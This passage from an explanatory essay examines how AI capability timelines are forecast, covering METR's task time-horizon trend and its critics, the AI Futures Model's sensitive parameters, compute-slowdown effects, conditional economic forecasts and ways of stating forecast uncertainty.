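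To get the error bars, METR resamples its tasks and attempts many times and refits the curve each time. The error bars therefore reflect how much the result varies with the tasks and attempts sampled. They don't cover errors in the human times or doubts about the shape of the curve.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it had an average 50% chance of success on tasks that take people that long. Its results varied widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

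### From a length to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, its next milestones follow from one line of arithmetic:

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target length / present length).

The logarithm counts how many doublings separate the two lengths. METR first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The usual target is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. That is 34.7 times the estimated horizon (167 divided by 4.82), so the horizon has to double 5.1 times to reach it. This takes about 36 months if each doubling takes seven months, and about 20 months if each takes four.

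| Present length | Doublings needed | 7-month doubling | 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h 49 min (low end) | 6.5 | 46 months (September 2029) | 26 months (January 2028) |
| 4 h 49 min (central) | 5.1 | 36 months (November 2028) | 20 months (July 2027) |
| 20 h 25 min (high end) | 3.0 | 21 months (August 2027) | 12 months (November 2026) |

The high end of the interval is 11 times the low end, but that range moves the forecast date by only about two years with the slower doubling time and 14 months with the faster one. The date depends on the logarithm of the present length, so getting that length wrong by a factor of two shifts the date by just one doubling time. But an error in the doubling time itself affects every doubling still to come.

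The doubling time depends on which years the forecaster fits. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at around 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days for the longer record. A writer who says the horizon "doubles every four months" is using the recent period, while "seven months" comes from the longer record. Both rates fit the periods they cover, but forecasts that extend them from the central value for Opus 4.5 differ by well over a year.

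Forecasters also choose a starting point, and that choice changes the date. Thomas Kwa, a lead author on METR's original paper, says its trend reaches a 167-hour horizon in 2030. With the same slope but starting from Opus 4.5, the date is November 2028. Horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, compared with about 2.4-fold if they had doubled every seven months. Starting from Opus 4.5 keeps those extra gains, while following the old line assumes, in effect, that progress will fall back to it.

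Forecasters often use judgement to adjust what a trend implies. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours the next month. In March, Cotra, who had joined METR by then, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already felt "much too conservative".

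### The measurements of 2026

The early 2026 results had very wide error bars. Cotra gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, relying on a report in The Decoder, gives "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. Since May, METR has noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

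METR responded with harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of such tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months.

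If a working week is 40 hours, 167 hours is 2.1 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about seven months from the release of GPT-6 Astra, or 14 months if the doubling time returns to seven months. The result also rules out the forecast in one corner of the table above, that models would reach 167 hours in November 2026. These comparisons assume that an hour on the new suite means the same as an hour on the old one.

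The update also tested the models on work that depends on judgement, where they did much worse. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A company can train a model intensively on problems with checkable answers, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. An extrapolation from checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence of when AI will choose research directions well.

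### What the measure does not mean

In January 2026 Kwa wrote down, for METR, the conclusions that people should not draw from the chart. The main points are these:

- The horizon isn't the length of time a model can work on its own. It refers to the human labour that the model can replace, and models usually finish much faster than people do.
- It isn't precise. Kwa had no idea whether the true value for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and thought it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the last.
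- It varies enormously between kinds of work. Horizons in mathematics are close to those in software, but on computer tasks that rely on vision they are 40 to 100 times shorter. For making coffee in the real world, Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed about two minutes.
- Length doesn't always predict difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a test built from freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a job and a model's success, although price ought to track the hours of work. Kwa doesn't know why.
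- The tasks are cleaner than real work. They need little background knowledge, they state their goals clearly, and AI companies train their models on problems of the same checkable kind.
- A model with a four-hour horizon can't take over every task shorter than four hours, because some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation either, since a model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways.
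- Nobody can state a 99% horizon yet. Measuring it would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones among them.
- A horizon of months or years has no settled meaning. Long human projects involve colleagues and a manager's feedback, and none of the tasks did.

METR corrects similar misreadings on the page with the chart. An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do any job, partly because the human times come from people new to the task. The right comparison is a new hire or a freelancer, who might need two hours for something an established employee does much faster. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

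Journalists have made several of these mistakes. Thompson's essay on myths about the graph reports that Sydney Von Arx of METR told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph". Faisal's headline, "AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work", leaves out the success rate and the kind of task. A more accurate version would say that, on METR's tests, the best models succeed about half the time at self-contained technical tasks that take a skilled person about a week. Faisal and Newsroom America also write that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. The long-run figure in the original paper was about seven months, so a reader who compares four months with the new figure of 3.6 would miss most of the acceleration.

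RAND's review has this problem in its summary, where Sarma and colleagues describe the horizon as the duration of tasks that agents "can complete autonomously", without giving a success rate. Its chapter on methods defines the horizon correctly.

### Criticism of the chart and METR's defence

Outside critics have attacked the tasks, the statistics and the use that forecasters make of the result.

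Transformer's *Against the METR graph* focuses on a finding in METR's original paper. METR had rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder than a tidy test. On the messier half, no model tested at the time had a success rate above 30%. Transformer argues that this should have been the main result, since METR itself accepted that messy tasks better represent real engineering. That's a good argument against reading the horizon as a measure of ordinary work, but it doesn't show whether models were improving more slowly on messy tasks, which a forecaster would also need to know.

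Another criticism concerns the curve. *How to game the METR plot* points out that raw accuracy on HCAST, the largest set of tasks in the suite, predicts the steady exponential trend if one assumes METR's formula. It adds that a model can gain a lot by getting a few long tasks right, through luck or overfitting. METR's own figures show that a few tasks can matter this much. When METR removed the tasks whose content is public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Five research-engineering tasks accounted for nearly all of the drop. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate.

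The estimates also depend on how the data are analysed. In March 2026, METR found and fixed a statistical mistake that had raised recent horizons by up to about a quarter. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by as much as 35% and could double their 80% horizons. Odd failures on very easy tasks also distort the fit, and can make a model's horizon longer. If METR counted Opus 4.6 as having succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the model's horizon would drop from 12 hours to nine, because the curve could then fall more steeply.

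Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether multiplying task length by the same factor always adds the same difficulty for AI. METR assumes a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of the time humans take. Fithian re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models using a flexible curve instead, and found that difficulty hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although the extrapolation formula counts both tenfold increases as the same number of doublings. A forecaster who fitted the trend while models were moving through the first range would have overestimated how fast they would move through the second.

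Defending METR's work on its site, Kwa argues that the slope of the long-run trend matters more than any single model's horizon. The tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even sizeable errors barely change the slope. If METR had overestimated every task length by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. Kwa concedes a colleague's point that most of the longer tasks lack measured human completion times. Their lengths are estimated, and a systematic error in those estimates could have made the acceleration of 2025 look larger or smaller than it was.

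An independent check by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports the defence. It redid the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger professionals had tended to take the harder tasks, which might change the slope.

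These errors affect a forecast less than the choice of period does. An error of a factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, so it shifts the arrival date by about eight months if the doubling time is seven months. A 10% error in that doubling time shifts the date in the Opus 4.5 calculation by less than four months. Switching from the seven-month trend to the four-month trend shifts the date by more than both errors combined.

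The slope is robust, but it describes only the kind of task METR uses. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. At 80% success, Naam's reconstruction of the METR trend gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. That is 177 times Google's internal figure and 133 times OpenAI's, which is therefore about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply.

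Naam got the 26.7 hours by converting scores on Epoch AI's capability index into METR hours, not from a METR measurement, so an error in the conversion would enlarge or shrink the gap. Some internal tasks may also be impossible, and if more than a fifth are, no model can reach 80% success on the whole set. Even so, a gap of that size would be hard to explain by conversion error alone, and one would expect a gap in this direction given Kwa's own warnings about messy work. The growth rate, which four months of data from one company can't establish, matters more to the dispute than the size of the gap, because a constant gap only delays the date by a fixed amount, while a slower doubling makes the delay longer the further ahead the forecast goes.

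### Simulation models

An extrapolation extends a trend without modeling its causes, while a simulation is meant to represent them. In 2020 Cotra's Biological Anchors report compared the computing power available for training AI with estimates of what the human brain uses, and gave a median forecast of around 2050. But estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and Sarma and colleagues note that modest changes in the biological assumptions move the forecast by decades.

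The AI Futures Model, from a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, has a similar structure but different anchors. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The group estimates how much "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, this will take. The model then simulates when effective compute will reach that level, accounting for AI's help with AI research along the way. The simulation continues past the Automated Coder to more capable systems.

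Setting the threshold is the hard part because nobody has built an Automated Coder. The original version took the threshold from METR's trend. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) now admit "huge weaknesses" in this approach. They don't know what task time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling will come faster than the last, and that assumption can move the result by decades.

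That assumption had already caused trouble for the group's earlier timelines model, which it published with its AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. In one version of that model, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The blogger titotal showed in June 2025 where this leads. If the first doubling takes *d* months, then all the doublings that will ever happen take

*d* + 0.9*d* + 0.81*d* + … = 10*d*.

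With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at 15 seconds or 15 hours. titotal objected that the assumed shape of the curve largely fixed the date, so the measurements hardly mattered, and that the authors had given too little reason for choosing that shape. Lifland replied publicly, acknowledging and correcting some of the errors titotal had found, but defended faster-than-exponential growth as plausible. One argument for it is that an AI able to do any human task would have no upper limit on its horizon, so growth would have to speed up at some point.

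In August 2026 the authors added two more ways to set the threshold. One uses revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. A simple version of this needs only three numbers:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (present uplift − 1)).

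Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses are a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the amount of uplift above 1. That amount must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19/1), or about 4.2, doublings. His guesses therefore imply that the Automated Coder will arrive after about 21 months, in May 2028. The formula is the same as for task length, but applied to uplift.

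The forecast date is also sensitive to the present uplift, which is poorly known. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff survey gave 4. If Kokotajlo's other two numbers stay the same, the forecast date for the Automated Coder is May 2029 with a present uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 with an uplift of 4. The required uplift is also a judgement. The full model's median is 32, and Kokotajlo lowered it to 20 because AI may do coding work less efficiently than people.

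Lifland and colleagues found that all three thresholds gave similar dates, which they considered "somewhat" encouraging. This is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs and the same simulation turned each threshold into a date. The authors also weight the three approaches differently and add their own judgement. Their medians for the Automated Coder ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, all on the condition that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. A report that gives "the model's" date should therefore name the author whose settings produced it.

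### How little data the models share

A model that forecasts AI ability from computing power needs examples of systems for which both are known. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, looked for such examples in the public record up to 12 August 2026. Costa had planned to forecast AI milestones but audited the evidence instead because the data could not support a forecast.

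Of the 62 systems in the audit, only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR task time horizon. Companies with closed models increasingly don't reveal how much computing power they used, and 19 of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate, including every one from 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, whose files anyone can download, had a compute estimate, but none had a METR horizon. A forecaster who draws a line through the seven points can't tell whether extra computing power, better algorithms or better data caused the improvement.

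Costa then counted the sources of 71 quantitative results and found that METR's current series supplied 52, or 73.2%. By a standard measure of concentration, that is equivalent to having fewer than two equally large sources. If METR's figures for how long people take on long tasks are wrong, most of the evidence is wrong in the same direction, so two forecasts that both rely on METR's series should count as less than two pieces of evidence.

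Changes to a test can also look like progress. METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, and Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both versions. The slope relating the logarithms of the two scores was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. On that estimate, a model with twice another's horizon on the old suite would have about 2.3 times the other's horizon on the new one. A doubling time of seven months on the old scale would become 5.8 months on the new scale without any change in the models. Seven models are too few to estimate the slope precisely, and Costa calculates that it would take about 31 to reliably detect a slope that differs from 1 by 10%. Even so, a forecaster who combines old and new scores should say so and explain how.

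Costa chose the 62 systems in the audit partly because they suited the planned analysis, so the percentages don't describe AI research as a whole. The audit also covers only public evidence. The companies may have far better data on their own models, which would help their forecasts, but outsiders would have no way to check those forecasts.

### Scenarios

A scenario can include things that trend lines don't, such as how a government reacts to a theft of model files. Its author starts from a view of how one event causes another and writes out the consequences. AI 2027 is the best-known example for AI, and Sarma and colleagues treat it as an exercise that follows one specific path in which AI takes over AI research.

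Adding detail to a scenario makes it more useful for planning but less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about an 11% chance. An author may therefore sincerely think that every step is likely and the whole story is unlikely. Readers tend to find a detailed story more likely, because it is easier to imagine.

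Planners can still ask which decisions a scenario would force, who would have to make them and how much warning there would be. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, the policies participants recommended varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they expected. A scenario can show how policy choices depend on such assumptions even if its dates are wrong. It doesn't justify a sentence such as "experts predict that AI will automate research in 2027" unless its author has separately given a probability for that event.

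## What has to stay true for the forecast to hold?

A forecast about AI can have a clear target and a sound method and still fail because the forecaster took something for granted. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa expects any reasonable model to show AI overtaking the best human researchers by the end of 2035, "unless AI progress hits a wall or is deliberately slowed". His forecast therefore depends on conditions in the world that a chip shortage or a new law could change. Kwa also made modelling choices, such as the shape of the curve that links better models to the share of AI research they automate, and new data may show that a choice was bad. Most forecasts also depend on beliefs that the forecaster never wrote down, often because nobody thought of them as assumptions.

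### If computing power grows more slowly

AI companies can't increase their computing power at the present rate forever, because chips, electricity and investors' money are limited. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth would do to METR's trend in the task time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute and on the quality of the algorithms, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which need computing power too. Because the horizon and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they conclude that the two growth rates are proportional:

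future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth).

If compute growth halves, the doubling time for task time horizons goes from seven months to 14. Whitfill and colleagues applied this relationship to OpenAI's spending projections, under which its computing power grows at about the old rate until 2028 and then more slowly. They forecast that a one-month time horizon at 50% success would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years.

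A slowdown delays distant targets more because more of the doublings they need come after it. Suppose the first four doublings take seven months each and later ones take 14. A target six doublings away moves from 42 months to 56, a delay of 14 months, while a target nine doublings away moves from 63 months to 98, a delay of 35 months.

Models have since improved faster than the trend these dates start from. Based on METR's November 2026 results, they could reach a one-month horizon during 2027, too early for a slowdown in 2028 to delay it. The calculation is still useful for more distant targets, but Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing power, not research labour, limits the search for better algorithms. This rules out what some forecasters expect, that AI researchers will speed up progress without more chips. In two families of open models, the horizon rose with training compute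 at a similar rate, but Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this check decisive.

### One parameter and 22 years

A modelling choice can matter even more than a shortage of chips. In the list of limitations that Kwa wrote for METR in January 2026, one item concerns the AI Futures Model, the simulation that gives a date for the Automated Coder. Kwa reports that a single parameter, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", can move that date between 2028 and 2050. (Kwa's note of February gives 2028 to 2049.)

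The parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the task time horizon is than the one before. In outline, the simulation uses it like this:

1. It starts with the growth in effective compute that the next doubling requires.
2. It multiplies that growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, by the factor to get the requirement for the following doubling, and repeats this for each later one.
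3. It adds up the requirements until the horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder.
4. It works out when the leading company will have that much effective compute.

A simpler version measures difficulty directly in months, like titotal's sum, but lets the ratio between one doubling and the next be any number *g* instead of 0.9. If the first doubling takes *d* months, then *n* doublings take

*d*(1 + *g* + *g*² + … + *g*^(*n*−1)) months.

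Suppose the first doubling starts in January 2026 and takes six months, and an Automated Coder needs 15 doublings. The horizon would then grow from five hours to about 80 years of full-time work.

| Factor *g* | The 15th doubling takes | All 15 take | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 days | 29 months | mid-2028 |
| 0.9 | 6 weeks | 48 months | around the start of 2030 |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 90 months | mid-2033 |
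| 1.1 | 23 months | 191 months | late 2041 |

The first doubling takes six months in every row, so a forecaster can't identify the right row from today's growth rate alone. Even two years of data might not be enough. After 25 months, the horizon would have doubled five times with a factor of 0.9 and just over four times with a factor of 1. The two horizons would differ by a factor of about 1.9, while METR's error bars for a single model have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. Comparisons between models are a little more precise, and forecasters can use many models, so the evidence builds up slowly.

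The measured trend sped up after 2024. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo leaned against reading this as evidence for a factor below 1, because scores on other tests had also started rising faster, including tests where theory gives no reason to expect ever-faster growth. He thought a likelier cause was that companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Companies couldn't keep expanding it at that pace once it took up most of their training compute, so growth should return towards its long-run average. METR's latest doubling time, about 3.6 months, shows no sign of this slowdown yet.

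With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, a factor of exactly 1 moved the forecast for the Automated Coder five years later, to 2034. But also using the recent doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030. Kokotajlo also doubted that the other settings should stay unchanged. Someone who expects steady doublings probably has a different idea of what a very long horizon means, and so of how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. Changing one input at a time can therefore produce a combination of settings that no forecaster believes.

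Kwa responded by building a model that doesn't use the task time horizon. It has eight parameters instead of 33, and its median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is in 2032, though Kwa doesn't put much weight on the exact dates. Kwa deliberately excluded growth in which each doubling is easier than the last, so the model's narrower range of dates comes partly from considering fewer possibilities.

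A journalist who quotes a date from a model like this should find out which input affects the date most and report the dates produced by at least two values of that input. For the invented example, "2033, or 2030 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last" would work fairly well.

### Beliefs that nobody wrote down

The AI Futures Project found an unstated assumption in the timelines model it published in April 2025. The model treated software research as if it never got harder, so if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, even after researchers had used up the easier ideas. The project writes that it "didn't realize this implicit assumption". It corrected the error and also lowered its estimate of how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. Together these changes made its forecast date for superhuman coding about two years later,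 although nothing about AI itself had changed.

A forecaster can't list every assumption a forecast depends on, but can allow for the unlisted ones. With Eli Lifland's settings, the December 2025 model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. Lifland's own median was mid-2032, mainly because he allowed for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. A report that quotes 2030 as Lifland's forecast would omit that allowance.

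### "Likely if nobody slows down"

Dropping a condition can turn a correct statement into a false one. Suppose that a forecaster gives some AI milestone a 60% chance of arriving by 2032 if nobody deliberately slows AI development, and a 10% chance if somebody does. The forecaster also gives a slowdown a 30% chance. The overall chance of the milestone is then

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.42 + 0.03 = 0.45.

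These numbers support "likely if nobody slows down" but not "likely" alone, because the milestone is more likely to miss the date than to meet it. An editor who cut the condition to save space, reasoning that a slowdown is improbable, would therefore make the forecast false. The 30% chance of a slowdown lowers the milestone's overall chance of meeting the date by 15 percentage points, and any chance of a slowdown above 20% would bring the overall chance below 50%.

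A conditional forecast alone doesn't give a reader the overall probability. The AI Futures Project's forecasts of November 2026, for example, assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. To calculate an overall probability, a reader also needs the chance of a slowdown and the forecast for a world that has one.

### What economists expect, with and without rapid progress

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked the same people for unconditional and conditional forecasts of the US economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants first forecast economic growth given everything they believed about AI and the world. They then forecast it three more times, assuming in turn that AI capabilities by 2030 best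 matched a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%.

The table shows each group's median forecast of annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP).

| Group | 2025–2029, unconditional | 2025–2029, if progress is rapid | 2045–2049, unconditional | 2045–2049, if progress is rapid |
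|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The headline "Economists expect AI to lift growth to 3.5%" would report a conditional forecast as an unconditional one. Economists expect 3.5% growth if AI progress is rapid, which they consider unlikely. Their unconditional forecast is 2.5%, barely above the 2.4% of 2025. The one-point difference between the two forecasts compounds over 25 years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), US GDP in 2050 would be $54.7 trillion with rapid progress and $43.7 trillion on the unconditional forecast, so the headline would overstate the economists' prediction by $11 trillion.

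The rapid scenario adds little to the unconditional forecast because its probability is low. If *x* is the growth that economists expect without rapid progress, then 2.5 = 0.14 × 3.5 + 0.86*x*, which makes *x* about 2.3%. This suggests that the chance of rapid progress adds about 0.2 percentage points to the forecast, though the estimate is rough because a weighted sum is exact for averages but not for medians.

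Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reposted the study's announcement, which keeps the condition but compares the 3.5% with actual growth in 2025 instead of the unconditional forecast. This hardly matters for growth, because actual growth and the unconditional forecast are almost the same, but it matters for labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The rate was 62.6% at the start of 2025, and the announcement gives 55% for 2050 with rapid progress. The economists' unconditional forecast for 2050 is 58.3%, so they expect more than half of that fall even without assuming rapid progress.

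The announcement also describes the 55% rate as "roughly 10 million fewer jobs". Karger and colleagues calculated this figure by comparing the rapid scenario with the slow one, in which participation falls to 59.2%. Readers who took it as the whole drop from today's level would badly underestimate that drop, because a fall from 62% to 55% would be about 19 million people at the present population.

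Even if everyone agreed that AI would progress rapidly, its effect on the economy would remain uncertain. Assuming rapid progress, the economists' median low and high forecasts for GDP growth in 2045–2049 were 1% and 7%, meant to span an 80% range. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they expected different economic effects from very capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. A growth forecast for 2049 also assumes that GDP will still be a useful measure and that the United States will still exist. Among the respondents with the highest growth forecasts, some pointed out that GDP might stop being useful in a radically changed world, and others that the country might no longer exist.

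The study is also better evidence about its participants than about economists in general. The team contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 of them (about 3%) completed the survey. The team gave more weight to economists from groups under-represented by years of experience and continent, but this changed the results little. The Forecasting Research Institute calls its participants "leading economists", but only two of the 69 came from the group the paper classed as well known.

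### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can affect its own outcome if people act on it. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts about AI attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. Their example is Moore's Law, which began as an observation about the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Chip companies started planning around it because each feared falling behind the others, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". It stayed accurate for so long partly because the industry worked hard to keep up with it.

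A forecast that affects its own outcome can have more than one right answer. Suppose investors will fund a project only if forecasters give it at least a 50% chance of success, and the project has an 80% chance with the money and a 20% chance without it. Published forecasts of 80% and 20% would both be right, because the first would lead investors to fund the project and the second would not.

Forecasts can also defeat themselves, for instance by prompting regulation. In the earlier example, the milestone had a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. Suppose now that a more alarming forecast makes governments more likely to act, so that the chance of a slowdown equals the published probability, *q*. The true chance of the milestone is then

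0.6(1 − *q*) + 0.1*q* = 0.6 − 0.5*q*.

Suppose that publishing a forecast of 60% would prompt governments to act, lowering the true chance to 30%. If the forecaster published 10% instead, few governments would act and the true chance would be 55%. In this example, only a forecast of 40% would still be accurate after people had reacted to it. Real forecasters don't know how governments will respond, but they can say whether their number already allows for a response.

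Stated conditions matter when judging a warning that led to prevention. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI will cause a major power cut by 2029. Governments then require new safeguards, and no power cut happens. If the forecaster said "60% unless governments require safeguards", the forecast was never tested, because its condition failed. If the forecaster said only "60%", the forecast included a view about how governments would respond and should count as a miss, although one miss at 60% is weak evidence of bad judgement.

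The warning may have been valuable in both cases, depending on what would have happened without the safeguards. We can't tell that from the absence of a power cut, because there would also have been no power cut if the danger had been imaginary. Better evidence would come from countries that didn't adopt the safeguards, attacks that the safeguards stopped, or tests on a copy of the old system. A forecaster with no such evidence shouldn't claim to have prevented anything.

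### Conditions that somebody can choose

Officials partly decide whether a slowdown or a safety rule happens, so Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasts that are conditional on policy. They also want governments to decide in advance which events would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own or AI automating more than half of AI research. Either event would require officials who had planned for slow progress to revise their assumptions.

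The survey of economists gives an example of a forecast for policymakers. Participants estimated the effect of each of six policies on its own. They expected a retraining programme to raise labour force participation in 2030 by one percentage point, or about 2.8 million people, if AI progress is rapid. They gave the programme only a 10% chance of becoming law. An official deciding whether to support it can use the estimated effect, but an investor predicting the size of the workforce also needs the chance that it becomes law.

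Policy questions need careful wording, because a conditional forecast doesn't necessarily measure the policy's effect. For example, governments might be most likely to pause AI development when a dangerous system is already close. Forecasters could then truthfully say that such a system is more likely to arrive by 2030 if there is a pause than if there isn't, even though the pause would delay it. Asking directly for the effect of a policy, as the economists' survey did, avoids this problem. Karger and colleagues give a similar warning about their scenarios, since a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways.

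Long lists of conditions can also make a forecast almost impossible to refute. If a forecast depends on five independent conditions and each has an 80% chance of holding, there is only a 33% chance that all five hold and the forecast can be tested. The rest of the time, its author can point to whichever condition failed. Vague conditions are worse. For example, "unless progress hits a wall" could excuse any failure if hitting a wall just means that progress stopped.

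Kwa avoids most of this problem by roughly defining a wall. Growth in computing power and human research labour would have to slow around 2030, while nobody finds a better design for AI systems and companies find nothing new worth spending their resources on. A chip shortage alone wouldn't qualify, and Kwa's model already assumes that computing power will grow more slowly after 2029. But outsiders would struggle to tell whether companies had run out of worthwhile uses for their resources, so the definition still leaves some room for argument.

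The objection is a good reason to keep lists of conditions short, but not to give up conditional forecasts. If a forecaster gives an outcome a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, one of the two forecasts can be tested whatever governments do. Weighting them by a 30% chance of a slowdown gives an overall forecast of 45%, which applies whether or not a slowdown happens. The forecaster still has to define a slowdown in advance, or people may argue about which forecast to check.

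## How should the uncertainty be stated?

A forecast such as "45% by 2032" gives one point on a curve. The forecaster presumably also has some view about 2028 and 2040, but most published forecasts leave that out. Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster divides up the probability of some AI milestone like this:

| Year | Chance that it arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
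|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 16% | 16% |
| 2028 | 14% | 30% |
| 2029 | 12% | 42% |
| 2030 | 10% | 52% |
| 2031 | 8% | 60% |
| Later or never | 40%, with no single year above 8% | |

The modal year is 2027. The median falls in 2030, because the running total passes 50% during that year, in about October if the 10% spreads evenly over the months. Someone could truthfully report this forecast in any of these ways:

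- The single likeliest year for the milestone is 2027.
- The milestone has an even chance of arriving by late 2030.
- There is an 84% chance that the milestone will not arrive in 2027.

Most readers would assume that these sentences came from an enthusiast, a moderate and a sceptic. They would also think that a forecaster who said "2027" last year and "2030" this year had changed their mind, although the first number may be a mode and the second a median. Several newspapers made this comparison when they covered AI 2027.

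### Modal years and medians

The most likely year depends on small differences in probability that few forecasters could defend. If this forecaster moved three percentage points from 2027 to 2028, the most likely year would become 2028, but the median would not change.

The mode also depends on the unit of time. If 30 of the remaining 40 percentage points fall between 2032 and 2039, the 2030s total 48%, against 42% for the years before 2030. The most likely decade is then the 2030s, even though the most likely year is 2027.

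If a forecaster gives "never" any probability, the forecast has no average date, because "never" has no date to average. A writer can leave out "never" and average the rest, but the result is a conditional forecast, like the LEAP panel's "by 2050" for AGI.

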